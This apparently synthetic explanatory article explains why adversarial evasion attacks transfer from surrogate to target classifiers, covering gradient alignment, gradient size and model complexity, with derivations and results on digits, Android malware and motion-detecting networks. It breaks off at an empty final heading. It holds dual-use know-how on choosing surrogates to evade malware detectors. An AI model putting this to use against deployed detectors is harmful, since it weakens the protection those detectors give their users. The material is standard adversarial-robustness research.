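# Gradient alignment, input-gradient size and model complexity as predictors of whether evasion attacks transfer

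## What is a transferred evasion attack, and what might predict its success?

An evasion attack is a small change to an input at test time that makes a trained classifier mislabel it. The input may be a photograph, a handwritten digit, a PDF file or an Android application. The attacker does not interfere with training. Other classifiers often mislabel the altered input too, including ones the attacker has never seen. This is called transfer, and it matters because many online services do not disclose their models. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists transfer among the established ways to attack a hidden model and says that researchers are still studying why it happens.

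### Scores, losses and input gradients

A two-class classifier usually computes a numerical score f(x) from the features x of the input. The features might be the brightness values of 784 pixels or the counts of keywords in a PDF file. The sign of the score decides the label. A malware detector, for example, labels a file malicious if the score is positive and legitimate if it is negative. The simplest case is a linear classifier, whose score is f(x) = w·x + b. It multiplies each feature by its weight in w, adds up the products and adds a constant b.

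A loss measures how badly the score disagrees with the true label y, which is either +1 or −1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes an input to raise the loss on that input. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) is the source of the three predictors discussed below. Its evasion attacks use the loss −y·f(x), which grows as the score moves towards the wrong side of zero.

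The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of this loss with respect to the input features. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that one pixel or keyword count increased slightly. The vector points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is w, so the input gradient has the same direction at every input, apart from a sign that depends on the true label. For a neural network, the direction changes from one input to the next.

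### The attack and its budget

A gradient-based attack computes the input gradient at the original input and takes a step along it. If the step takes the input beyond the attacker's limit, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats this from the new point until the loss stops rising, which typically takes about a hundred rounds in the version Demontis and colleagues use. The fast gradient method needs less computation because it takes a single step of the full permitted length.

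The perturbation budget ε limits how large a change the attacker may make. It is meaningful only for a given norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change. Three norms are in common use.

The l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the features, suits malware. In the Android experiments of Demontis and colleagues, each application has 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission, so an l1 budget of 30 lets the attacker change up to 30 of them. The attacker may only add features, since removing one could break the malicious program.

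The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a digit image of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, an l2 budget of 1 can turn one pixel from black to white, or shift every pixel by 1/28 (about 0.036), which is hard to see.

The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the size of its largest change to any single feature. *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu and Zhu, 2020) attacks photographs with an l-infinity budget of 15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, so every pixel may change by up to 15 levels at once.

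An attacker must also choose whether to stop as soon as the label flips or to push the input as far into the wrong class as the budget permits. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) argues for the second option, because a defender could stop an input that barely crosses the boundary by moving the decision threshold a little.

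The choice makes a large difference to transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Changes with a root-mean-square size of 1.2 to 1.6 brightness levels always fooled the network used to compute them, but the other networks mislabelled at most 16% of the images. At about 23 levels, the other networks mislabelled between 61% and 95%. The direction of the change matters as well as its size, since random noise of about the same strength caused errors on no more than a third of the images.

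### Surrogate and target

The target is the model the attacker wants to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target completely and computes the attack on it directly. In a transferred attack, the attacker trains a separate model, the surrogate, computes the attack on it, and submits the result to the target. The transfer rate is the share of inputs that the target gets wrong under attacks computed on the surrogate. Liu and colleagues report the share that the target still gets right, so the percentages above are 100 minus theirs.

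Studies differ in how much knowledge they give the attacker. Demontis and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which features the target uses and can collect similar data, but has no access to the target, not even to query it for labels. In their digit experiments, where a classifier distinguishes 8s from 9s, they train the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 different ones. They call this a black-box attack. In NIST's terminology it would be closer to gray-box, where the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the feature representation or data from the same distribution. Other researchers let the attacker query the target and train the surrogate on its answers, which makes the attacker considerably stronger.

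### Regularization and complexity

Two models trained on the same data by the same algorithm can still differ in complexity, which is a model's freedom to fit its training data. Complexity is usually reduced by regularization, where the algorithm minimizes the training error plus a penalty on large weights. A setting controls the balance between the two, and raising it strengthens the penalty in some algorithms but weakens it in others.

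A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary between two classes to leave a wide margin on either side. Its setting C multiplies the training error rather than the penalty on large weights, so a smaller C means stronger regularization. The same is true of logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. A ridge classifier, which is also linear, fits its weights by least squares and multiplies the penalty by α, so a larger α means stronger regularization. The corresponding setting in neural networks is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, and a larger value also means stronger regularization.

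Demontis and colleagues used each algorithm to train a high-complexity and a low-complexity model, choosing settings that gave similar accuracy on unattacked digits. The algorithms also included SVMs with an RBF kernel, which score an input by its closeness to training examples and can draw curved boundaries, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

| Learning algorithm | Setting | Complexity falls when the setting is | High-complexity version | Low-complexity version |
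|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C | smaller | 100 | 0.01 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | C | smaller | 100 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | C | smaller | 10 | 1 |
| Ridge classifier | α | larger | 1 | 10 |
| Neural network | weight decay | larger | 0 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | maximum tree depth | smaller | no limit | 8 |

Complexity can be compared only within a row, because the parameters in different rows are on different scales. A linear SVM with C = 1 and a ridge classifier with α = 1, for example, are not necessarily equally complex.

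### Early experiments on transfer

Researchers studied evasion before they took an interest in transfer. NIST traces evasion to work from 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. Biggio and colleagues introduced the use of a surrogate in a 2013 paper on attacking detectors of malicious PDF files. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can hardly remove any without corrupting it, so the attack could only increase keyword counts. When the attacker had full knowledge of a linear SVM, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade it. The researchers then attacked without full knowledge of the target, using surrogates trained on only 100 files labelled by the target, a fifth as many as the target had trained on. These attacks succeeded only slightly less often. The test favoured the attacker, however, who knew the target's type of classifier and used the same type for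 the surrogate.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) tested whether attacks also transfer from one learning algorithm to another. The study trained neural networks, logistic regression, SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on handwritten digits. Attacks computed on logistic regression made the SVM mislabel 91.43% of the images and the decision tree 87.42%. With a logistic regression surrogate and 800 queries, attacks also made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of the images, respectively.

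But the results varied widely with the target. The decision tree mislabelled between 47.20% and 89.29% of the attacks, depending on the surrogate, and the neural network between 0.82% and 38.27%. The exact ranges are only a rough guide, because the attacks computed on the decision tree changed the images far less than the others did (an average l1 size of 1.05%, against 11.5%), but some targets still appeared easier to fool than others.

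Liu and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between ImageNet networks whose input gradients were almost perpendicular. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients of each pair of networks, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and the averages lay between 0.01 and 0.04. Similar gradients would be an obvious explanation for transfer, because a step that raises one model's loss would also raise the other's. Demontis and colleagues later cited this work as evidence that gradients do align between models, which is hard to reconcile with those averages.

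### What the experiments left unexplained

By this point, researchers knew that attacks transfer, often at high rates and between quite different models, but they could not predict which surrogate would work against which target.

How often an attack transfers between two networks can depend strongly on which network it was computed on. Wu and Zhu tested pairs of ImageNet networks, using only photographs that all the networks had labelled correctly. Attacks computed on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 in 58.7% of cases, but attacks computed on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 in only 15.9%. Liu and colleagues found a smaller gap, with 89% transferring from ResNet-152 to GoogLeNet and 61% the other way. Closely related networks show less difference between directions, and Wu and Zhu found rates of about 91% both ways between VGG-13 and VGG-16.

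Similarity alone cannot explain why attacks transfer better from model A to model B than from B to A, because it is the same in both directions. The angle between the two models' gradients, for example, does not depend on which model is the surrogate. Wu and Zhu concluded that similarity-based explanations are quite limited. A complete explanation needs at least one quantity that belongs only to the target or only to the surrogate.

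Recent work suggests that the surrogate's own properties affect how well attacks transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares ordinary image classifiers with adversarially trained ones, which are trained on attacked images with the correct labels to make them harder to fool. Yet attacks computed on adversarially trained surrogates reduced the targets' accuracy more than attacks computed on ordinary ones, both within and between two families of network architecture.

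Demontis and colleagues proposed three predictors, which divide the matter between the two models:

- **Gradient size (S)** belongs to the target. It is the length of the target's input gradient, averaged over test inputs, and it indicates how strongly the target's loss can react to a small change.
- **Gradient alignment (R)** belongs to the pair. It is the cosine that Liu and colleagues had measured, and it indicates how much of the possible damage an attack retains when the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient instead of the target's.
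- **Loss variability (V)** belongs to the surrogate. It is the amount by which the surrogate's loss at a given input would vary if the attacker had trained on a different sample of similar data. Where it is high, the attack may exploit an accident of one training set that the target does not share.

When two models swap roles, R stays the same, but S and V change because each now describes the other model. The three measures together are therefore at least compatible with results as different as 58.7% in one direction and 15.9% in the other.

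## How do the angle and length of input gradients determine a transferred attack's effect?

To a first approximation, a transferred attack raises the target's loss by the product of the perturbation budget ε, the size of the target's input gradient, and the cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's. Demontis and colleagues derive this product and take their measures of gradient size, S, and gradient alignment, R, from it. The product does not include loss variability, V, because the derivation starts from a surrogate that the attacker has already trained.

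### The derivation for an l2 budget

Let g be the target's input gradient at the original input x, ĝ the surrogate's gradient at the same input, and δ the perturbation that the attacker adds. Close to x, a straight-line approximation can stand in for the target's loss:

target's loss at x + δ ≈ target's loss at x + δ·g

The dot product δ·g multiplies the change in each feature by the rate at which the target's loss rises with that feature, and adds up the results. The attacker wants to maximize δ·g but does not know g, so they instead maximize δ·ĝ, the rise in the surrogate's loss, over all perturbations of l2 length at most ε.

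A dot product equals the two vectors' lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between them. For a given length of δ it is therefore largest when δ points the same way as ĝ, and the best perturbation is

δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

where ‖ĝ‖ is the l2 length of ĝ. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction, so it makes no difference to the attack whether the surrogate's gradient is long or short. Putting this δ into the approximation for the target gives

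transferred rise ≈ ε (ĝ·g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε × ‖g‖ × cosine of the angle between ĝ and g

In a white-box attack the attacker can follow g itself. The cosine is then 1 and the rise is ε‖g‖. Dividing the transferred rise by the white-box rise leaves the cosine alone. The two predictors at an input x with label y are therefore

S(x, y) = ‖g‖

R(x, y) = (ĝ·g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

Demontis and colleagues average the gradient alignment R and the length of the target's gradient separately over test inputs. The product of these averages need not equal the average rise in the target's loss, since the gradients may align worst on the inputs where the target's gradient is longest. This problem does not arise for two linear classifiers. Changing the true label flips the sign of both gradients, so R is the cosine between the two weight vectors at every input.

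A transferred attack raises the target's loss, if only slightly, when the cosine is positive and lowers it when the cosine is negative. Random noise does neither on average, because its expected dot product with any fixed vector is zero, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out. This fits the weak effect of noise in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

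### A worked example

Suppose an input has two features and the attack has a budget of ε = 0.5. The surrogate's gradient is (10, 0.1), so its loss depends almost entirely on the first feature. The target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and its loss depends somewhat more on the second feature than on the first.

The dot product of the two gradients is 10 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 30.4, and the surrogate's gradient length is almost exactly 10. The cosine is therefore 30.4 / (10 × 5), or about 0.61.

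The attacker's perturbation is roughly (0.5, 0.005), which raises the target's loss by 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.005 = 1.52. With full knowledge of the target, the attacker would have chosen (0.3, 0.4) and raised the loss by 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5. The transferred attack achieves 61% of the white-box increase, which matches the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients.

### Other norms need other ratios

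The l2 norm is a special case of a general rule for white-box attacks. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state that, to first order, an attack can raise the loss by at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Which norm is the dual depends on the norm that limits the attacker's perturbation. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l1 and l-infinity are each other's. Demontis and colleagues accordingly define S with the dual norm. For example, the gradient (3, 4) has size 5 against an l2 attack, 3 + 4 = 7 against an l-infinity attack and 4, its largest entry, against an l1 attack.

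Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker may change every feature by up to ε. The best perturbation is ε times the sign of each entry of the gradient, which is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. In the example, all entries of the surrogate's and target's gradients are positive, so the transferred attack and the white-box attack are the same perturbation, (0.5, 0.5), even though the gradients are more than 50 degrees apart.

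An l1 constraint limits the total change across all features, so the attacker puts the whole change into the feature where it raises the loss most. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the solution as a change of ε in the feature with the largest gradient entry, with the same sign as that entry. The surrogate's largest entry is the first and the target's is the second, so the transferred attack changes only the first feature. This still raises the target's loss, because the target also responds to that feature, but less than changing the second would.

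| Norm of the budget | Transferred perturbation | White-box perturbation | Transferred rise | White-box rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | (0.5, 0.005) | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.52 | 2.5 | 0.61 |
| l-infinity | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| l1 | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 |

The rises in different rows are not a fair comparison of the norms, since a budget of 0.5 permits a much larger total change under l-infinity than under l1. The ratios are comparable, and only the l2 ratio equals the cosine. The exact ratios for the other two norms are

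l-infinity: Σ sign(ĝᵢ) gᵢ / Σ |gᵢ|

l1: sign(ĝⱼ) gⱼ / max |gᵢ|, where j is the surrogate's largest entry in absolute value

For norms in between, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives a formula for the best first step under any lp budget. The step changes feature i by ε sign(ĝᵢ) (|ĝᵢ| / ‖ĝ‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. At q = 2 this is the l2 solution. As q falls towards 1, the sizes of the entries of ĝ matter less, and at q = 1 only their signs matter. The matching ratio for any of these norms is δ·g divided by ε‖g‖_q.

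The definition of alignment changes for other norms, and the change can be large, although Demontis and colleagues say it only "slightly changes". Suppose the surrogate's gradient were (10, −0.1) instead of (10, 0.1). The cosine would drop only from 0.61 to 0.59, but under l-infinity the perturbation would become (0.5, −0.5) and the target's loss would fall by 0.5. A feature that barely affects the surrogate would have turned a perfect attack into one that lowers the target's loss. Demontis and colleagues also report the plain cosine for their Android malware experiments, which use an l1 budget, where it can indicate transfer but need not equal the exact ratio.

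For l-infinity attacks, *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) instead uses the cosine between the two gradients' sign vectors, which is the share of features where the signs agree minus the share where they disagree. This is closer to the exact ratio, but it weights all features equally, whereas the exact ratio weights each feature by its effect on the target. For the surrogate gradient (10, −0.1), the sign cosine is 0 and the exact ratio is −1/7.

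The choice of norm also affects how gradient size grows with the number of features. Against an l-infinity attack, S is a sum over all the features, so many small entries can add up to a large total. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of the gradient's sign, raised the error rate to 99%. The norm matters less for S when comparing similar networks with inputs of the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained a set of convolutional networks on small photographs and found that the l1 and l2 lengths of their gradients were almost exactly proportional, so either length would rank the networks in nearly the same order.

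### From a rise in loss to a wrong label

If the target's gradient were (0.6, 0.8) instead of (3, 4), it would point in the same direction but be one fifth as long. Its cosine with the surrogate's gradient would still be 0.61, and the transferred attack would still achieve 61% of the white-box rise. But under l2 both rises would shrink to a fifth, the transferred attack's to 0.30 and the white-box attack's to 0.5.

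Whether the label changes also depends on the target's score before the attack. Suppose that both targets start with a score of 1 on the correct side of zero. With the loss −y·f(x), each unit of added loss moves the score one unit towards the wrong side, so the attack must raise the loss by more than 1 to change the label. It fools the first target, moving its score to 0.52 on the wrong side. The second target's score is still 0.70 on the correct side, and even a white-box attack would leave it at 0.5. The equal starting scores matter because dividing all of the first target's scores by five would also divide its gradient by five, but the attack would still fool it.

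In general, the transferred attack succeeds under the l2 approximation if

ε × S × R > starting score on the correct side

The smallest sufficient budget is the starting score divided by S × R, which is about 0.33 for the first target and 1.64 for the second. White-box attacks need 0.2 and 1, respectively. *DeepFool* (2015), an algorithm that searches for the smallest change that flips a label, uses the white-box form of this rule. It divides the score by the dual norm of the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, takes a step of that length, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

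The condition also implies that an attack can transfer despite a low cosine if the budget or the target gradient is large enough.

Experiments on transfer usually count wrong labels, and the cosine does not give the exact ratio of transferred to white-box errors, even under l2. On the first target, the white-box attack raises the loss by 2.5, so it succeeds when the starting score is 1 or 2 but fails when it is 3. The transferred attack succeeds at 1 but fails at 2 and 3. Over a whole test set, the ratio therefore depends on how the starting scores are spread. It probably increases with alignment, but the derivation gives no reason for it to equal the cosine.

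Losses other than −y·f(x) can track the error rate less closely. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed networks whose average loss on unattacked test images began to rise after about 40 rounds of training while their error rate kept falling. They warn against treating a rise in loss as equivalent to a drop in accuracy.

### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula is exact if the target's score is linear in the features, the loss is linear in the score, and the budget is the only limit on the attacker. A linear SVM attacked through the loss −y·f(x) meets the first two conditions.

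If the loss is curved but the scores are linear, the attacker's best perturbation stays the same. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) states this for the sign step and any convex loss that never increases as the score moves towards the correct side. The amount by which the loss rises does change. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), and the first target's starting score of 1, the l2 white-box attack raises the loss by 1.39 and the transferred attack by 0.67, a ratio of 0.49 instead of 0.61. Changing the loss does not affect the scores, and therefore the labels, that each attack produces.

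Ignoring curvature in the model itself is a more serious omission. A neural network's gradient changes between x and x + δ, but the straight-line approximation treats it as constant. If the target's loss curves upward along the attack with a second derivative of 4, for example, a step of length 0.5 adds another ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the rise of 1.52. If it curves downward by as much, the rise is only about 1. Doubling the budget doubles the first-order rise but quadruples this correction. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows that a single model's loss can change by no more than the first-order term plus a measure of how far the loss departs from a straight line within the budget.

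Curvature in the surrogate's loss also matters, because the best perturbation then depends on the gradient at the point where the attack ends, which the attacker does not know in advance. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* expresses this as an equation with δ on both sides. The one-step perturbation above is only a first guess at the solution.

How much curvature matters depends on the budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked networks trained by six different methods with an l-infinity budget of 0.5% of the brightness range. The average size of a network's gradient almost determined how vulnerable it was, regardless of the training method. The attacks took many steps and could have exploited curvature, so this is good evidence for the first-order formula at that budget. But Wu and Zhu's transferred attacks on photographs had a budget about twelve times as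 large, so the result may not apply to them. Demontis and colleagues expect the approximation to hold at larger budgets when the target is strongly regularized, because such models tend to have less curvature.

The derivation also lets features take any value, but pixel values are bounded. This often matters little for l2 and l-infinity attacks on images, but it greatly changes l1 attacks. Croce and Hein use an l1 budget of 12 on images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1. No value can change by more than 1, so the attacker pushes the most useful one to its limit, then the next, until the budget runs out. For images with uniformly random values, the best step typically changes more than 24 of them.

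Such limits can even help an attack to transfer. Suppose that the two features in the example start at 0.8 and 0.3 and cannot exceed 1. The attacker can increase the first feature, to which the surrogate is more sensitive, by only 0.2 and has to use the other 0.3 of the l1 budget on the second, which affects the target's loss more. The target's loss rises by 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.8 instead of 1.5, and the ratio to the white-box attack improves from 0.75 to 0.9.

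The Android features are more restricted still, because they are binary and can only be added. With a budget of 30, an attacker following the surrogate's gradient adds the 30 missing features with the largest positive gradient entries. To first order, the rise on the target is the sum of the target's own gradient entries for those 30 features. The cosine, however, covers all 5,000 features, including those the application already has, which the attacker cannot change. Each addition is also a full jump from 0 to 1, so for a nonlinear target the first-order approximation has to hold over the whole jump.

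A many-step attack recomputes the surrogate's gradient at every new point, and the total rise in the target's loss is roughly the sum of the rises over the individual steps. The attack's effect therefore depends on the gradient alignment along the path, which may differ from the alignment at the original input.

Jiang and Chen found such a difference in ten-step l-infinity attacks on ImageNet photographs. They studied a common modification that randomly resizes and pads the image at every step, and looked for measurements that could identify the images on which it changed the outcome. The shift in sign alignment at the original image did not identify them for any of the eight surrogate-target pairs. Alignment averaged over the ten steps correlated weakly with the outcome in all eight, with a median correlation of 0.22. The target's margin, summed along the path, had a stronger correlation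 of 0.34, but this still accounts for only 12% of the variation between images. The test examined a change to the attack, not the attack's overall success, but it gives reason to doubt that R at the original input can identify the individual images on which a many-step attack will transfer.

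## Does gradient alignment predict which surrogate will succeed?

In Demontis and colleagues' experiments, gradient alignment predicted almost perfectly how surrogates for a given target would rank by transfer success on handwritten digits, but only roughly on Android malware. Later studies of deeper networks found attacks that transfer even though the average cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients is close to zero or negative. They also found a case where the better-aligned of two attacks transferred less often.

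### The digit and malware experiments

The digit experiments use the 8s and 9s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Demontis and colleagues repeated them ten times with different training and test splits, each time attacking 1,000 test images with l2 budgets of up to 5. They also tried surrogates trained on a fifth of the usual 5,900 images.

The models were the high- and low-complexity versions in the earlier table, and the neural networks had two hidden layers of 50 units. Random forests served only as targets, because they have no gradient to follow. The other ten models served as both surrogates and targets, which gives 100 pairs. In ten of these pairs, the surrogate and target are the same kind of model with the same settings and differ only in their training images.

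The malware experiments use DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android applications. An application counts as malicious if at least five of ten antivirus scanners flag it. Each application is described by about a million yes-or-no features. The researchers kept the 5,000 that best separated the two classes, which lowered the detection rate by only about 2%. They trained on 30,000 applications and attacked 1,000 malicious ones by adding up to 30 features to each. The model families were the same, with a few changed settings, such as 200 hidden units instead of 50. An attack succeeded if the detector classified the malware as legitimate, with its threshold set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate applications.

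### Similar perturbations and similar error rates

Demontis and colleagues compared the average alignment of each pair of models with two outcomes:

- **Perturbation similarity** is the correlation between the perturbation computed on the surrogate and the one computed on the target.
- **The error ratio** is the target's error rate under the transferred attack divided by its error rate under the white-box attack.

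| Experiment | Outcome | Budget | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Perturbation similarity | 5 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Digits | Error ratio | 1 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Malware | Perturbation similarity | 30 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Malware | Error ratio | 5 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The Pearson coefficient is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line. Kendall's coefficient uses only the ranking. It is the share of comparisons in which the better-aligned pair also has the higher outcome, minus the share in which it has the lower outcome.

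The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because for linear models the two measures being compared are nearly the same quantity. To first order, the best l2 perturbation points along the gradient, so the cosine between two such perturbations equals the cosine between the two gradients. Pearson's coefficient is also a cosine, taken after subtracting each vector's average. The result does confirm that curvature and pixel limits distort the relationship only somewhat at a budget of 5. Between two high-complexity linear SVMs, for example, the gradients have a cosine of 0.14 but the perturbations have a correlation of 0.31. Pixel limits are a likely reason, since a black pixel can only become lighter, whichever model the attacker uses.

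The error ratio is a stronger test, because the derivation does not determine how many wrong labels a rise in loss produces. On the digits, alignment accounts for about 83% of the variation in the ratio (the square of the 0.91 correlation), and the better-aligned of two pairs has the higher ratio about 86% of the time.

However, the cosine overstates how much of the white-box error remains when the attack is transferred. Based on the study's rounded figures, the ratio of transfer error to white-box error is below the cosine in all 100 pairs of models tested on digits. For example, two high-complexity neural networks have a cosine of 0.65, but the transferred attack causes an error rate of 11% and the white-box attack 31%, a ratio of 0.35.

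The correlations also rest on less evidence than 100 pairs would suggest, because the pairs combine only ten kinds of model and alignment on the digits is almost the same when surrogate and target swap roles. The study's very small p-values (below 10⁻¹⁰) are unreliable if the tests treated the pairs as independent.

### Ranking the surrogates for one target

An attacker usually has one target and needs to choose a surrogate. The table gives the digit results at a budget of 1 for two targets, a high-complexity and a low-complexity linear SVM. White-box attacks at this budget cause error rates of 96% on the high-complexity SVM and 19% on the low-complexity one.

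| Surrogate | Alignment with high-complexity SVM | Its error rate | Alignment with low-complexity SVM | Its error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, high complexity | 0.12 | 8% | 0.26 | 4% |
| Linear SVM, high | 0.14 | 9% | 0.35 | 5% |
| Logistic, high | 0.18 | 12% | 0.45 | 6% |
| Ridge, low | 0.22 | 15% | 0.49 | 7% |
| RBF SVM, high | 0.25 | 19% | 0.69 | 10% |
| Logistic, low | 0.26 | 19% | 0.64 | 9% |
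| Neural network, high | 0.26 | 20% | 0.68 | 10% |
| Neural network, low | 0.30 | 24% | 0.81 | 12% |
| RBF SVM, low | 0.30 | 25% | 0.83 | 13% |
| Linear SVM, low | 0.32 | 28% | 0.88 | 14% |

For both targets, ranking the surrogates by alignment gives the same order as ranking them by the errors they cause. Apart from ties, this also holds for six of the other eight targets. The exceptions are the two neural networks, where a few neighbouring surrogates are out of order by one percentage point. This is stronger evidence that alignment predicts transfer than the correlation of 0.91, which mixes different targets.

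Alignment does not show which target is easier to fool. The low-complexity SVM surrogate has an alignment of 0.88 with the low-complexity target and 0.32 with the high-complexity one, yet it causes twice as many errors on the high-complexity target. That target has larger input gradients, so even a poorly aligned attack causes more errors on it. Demontis and colleagues therefore describe alignment as only a relative measure of transferability.

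Surprisingly, an attacker who copies the high-complexity SVM's algorithm and settings gets almost the worst surrogate for it. Two such SVMs trained on different images have an alignment of only 0.14, while two low-complexity ones reach 0.88. A simple model explains most of this. Suppose a linear classifier's weights are the sum of a common part, which any sample of digits would produce, and a random part, which depends on the particular sample. With 784 weights, the random parts of two classifiers are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the common part, so the cosine between two classifiers of the same kind is about the common part's share of the weight vector's squared length. That share would be 14% for the high-complexity SVM and 88% for the low-complexity one.

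The model also predicts a cosine of about 0.35 (the square root of 0.14 × 0.88) between a high-complexity SVM and a low-complexity one. The measured values are 0.32 and 0.35, depending on which is the surrogate. A second high-complexity SVM used as the surrogate adds its own sampling noise to the target's, whereas a strongly regularized surrogate adds little. The model is less accurate for the low-complexity SVM and the high-complexity ridge classifier, where it predicts 0.40 but the measured alignment is 0.26. The two algorithms probably also differ in the common part of their gradients.

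The choice of surrogate matters less at larger budgets. At a budget of 5, eight of the ten surrogates cause an error rate of at least 94% on the high-complexity SVM, and even its poorly aligned copy causes 83%.

### Why alignment predicts less well on malware

On the malware data, alignment accounts for only about 48% of the variation in the error ratio, and the better-aligned of two pairs has the higher ratio about 74% of the time. One reason the prediction is not stronger is that the attack has an l1 budget, and under that budget the plain cosine does not give the exact ratio even to first order.

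The error ratio is also a poor measure of transfer for some of these detectors, because they miss a fair amount of malware without any attack. The low-complexity linear SVM misses 12% of unmodified malware and 27% under a white-box attack that adds five features, so a transferred attack with no effect would score 0.12/0.27, or 0.44. The same attack would score 0.08 on the high-complexity ridge classifier, which misses 8% without an attack and 99% under a white-box one. Subtracting the unattacked error from both rates would remove this difference.

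An attacker choosing by alignment could still pick a less effective surrogate. For the high-complexity linear SVM, the best-aligned surrogate is the low-complexity ridge classifier, at 0.44, and its attacks evade the target 53% of the time. The low-complexity logistic classifier has an alignment of only 0.36, but its attacks succeed 70% of the time. Alignment was also less consistent than on the digits. When the ridge classifier is the target and the SVM is the surrogate, their alignment falls from 0.44 to 0.10. The cosine is symmetric, so the difference apparently comes from training the same two kinds of model on different applications.

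Very low alignment was more informative. The high-complexity ridge classifier has an alignment of at most 0.18 with every surrogate outside its own family, and attacks from those surrogates that add five features evade it at most 15% of the time. Attacks from the low-complexity ridge classifier, which has an alignment of 0.51 with it, succeed 44% of the time. White-box attacks succeed 99% of the time, so the target is vulnerable, but the surrogates outside its family rely on different features.

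### Transfer between networks with no average alignment

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) found a different pattern in networks that detect motion. It compares 50 versions of flyvis, a network whose wiring follows the fruit fly's visual system, with six convolutional networks trained on the same task. The input is a short film of a moving grating, and an attack succeeds if it makes the network output a direction more than 90 degrees from the true one.

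Dhawan measured transfer at two kinds of budget. The first is the smallest budget that fools the surrogate, so it varies by surrogate. The second depends only on the grating's contrast and is the same for all surrogates. The results are averages over two contrasts and two directions of motion.

| Surrogate and target | Mean cosine | Transfer at surrogate's smallest budget | Transfer at shared budget |
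|---|---|---|---|
| Two flyvis models | 0.137 | 14.8% | 61.2% |
| Two convolutional networks, same size | −0.076 | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Two convolutional networks, different sizes | 0.027 | 27.1% | 42.7% |
| Flyvis to convolutional | −0.005 | 10.9% | 44.5% |
| Convolutional to flyvis | −0.005 | 10.7% | 24.9% |

Attacks often transferred between convolutional networks of the same size, even though their average gradient cosine was slightly negative. Under an l2 budget, a negative cosine should make a small transferred attack counterproductive, but these attacks had an l-infinity budget, for which the sign of the cosine is not decisive. The contrast with the digit experiments is still striking. Random noise cannot explain the successes, since none of 660 random perturbations at the smallest successful budget reversed the reported direction on the model under attack.

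The result for networks of the same size rests on only 24 attacks. There are two networks of each size, which gives six combinations of surrogate and target, each tested under four conditions. The transfer rates of 29.2% and 50.0% are 7 and 12 successes. Even if the attacks were independent, the 95% interval around 29.2% would run from about 15% to 49%. The average cosine rests on even fewer distinct values, because swapping surrogate and target does not change the cosine.

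An average can also hide cases in which the gradients align. If the cosine were 0.5 in a quarter of cases and −0.27 in the rest, the average would be about −0.08, but the first-order formula would still predict transfer in that quarter. Ruling this out would require comparing the cosine and the outcome for each attack.

The results between flyvis and convolutional networks are less striking but better supported, because they cover 300 pairs of models in each direction. The average cosine between their gradients was almost exactly zero, yet 44.5% of attacks transferred from flyvis to the convolutional networks at the shared budget. Only 24.9% transferred the other way, and alignment alone cannot explain this difference.

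The models may share a weakness that does not show up in their gradients at the original film. Dhawan found that a simple grating moving in the opposite direction also reverses the reported direction, though it typically needs about twice the budget of an optimized attack. An attack on one model could gradually build up a similar pattern and so fool other models, even if the first steps of an attack on each model would be quite different.

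### Alignment changes during an attack

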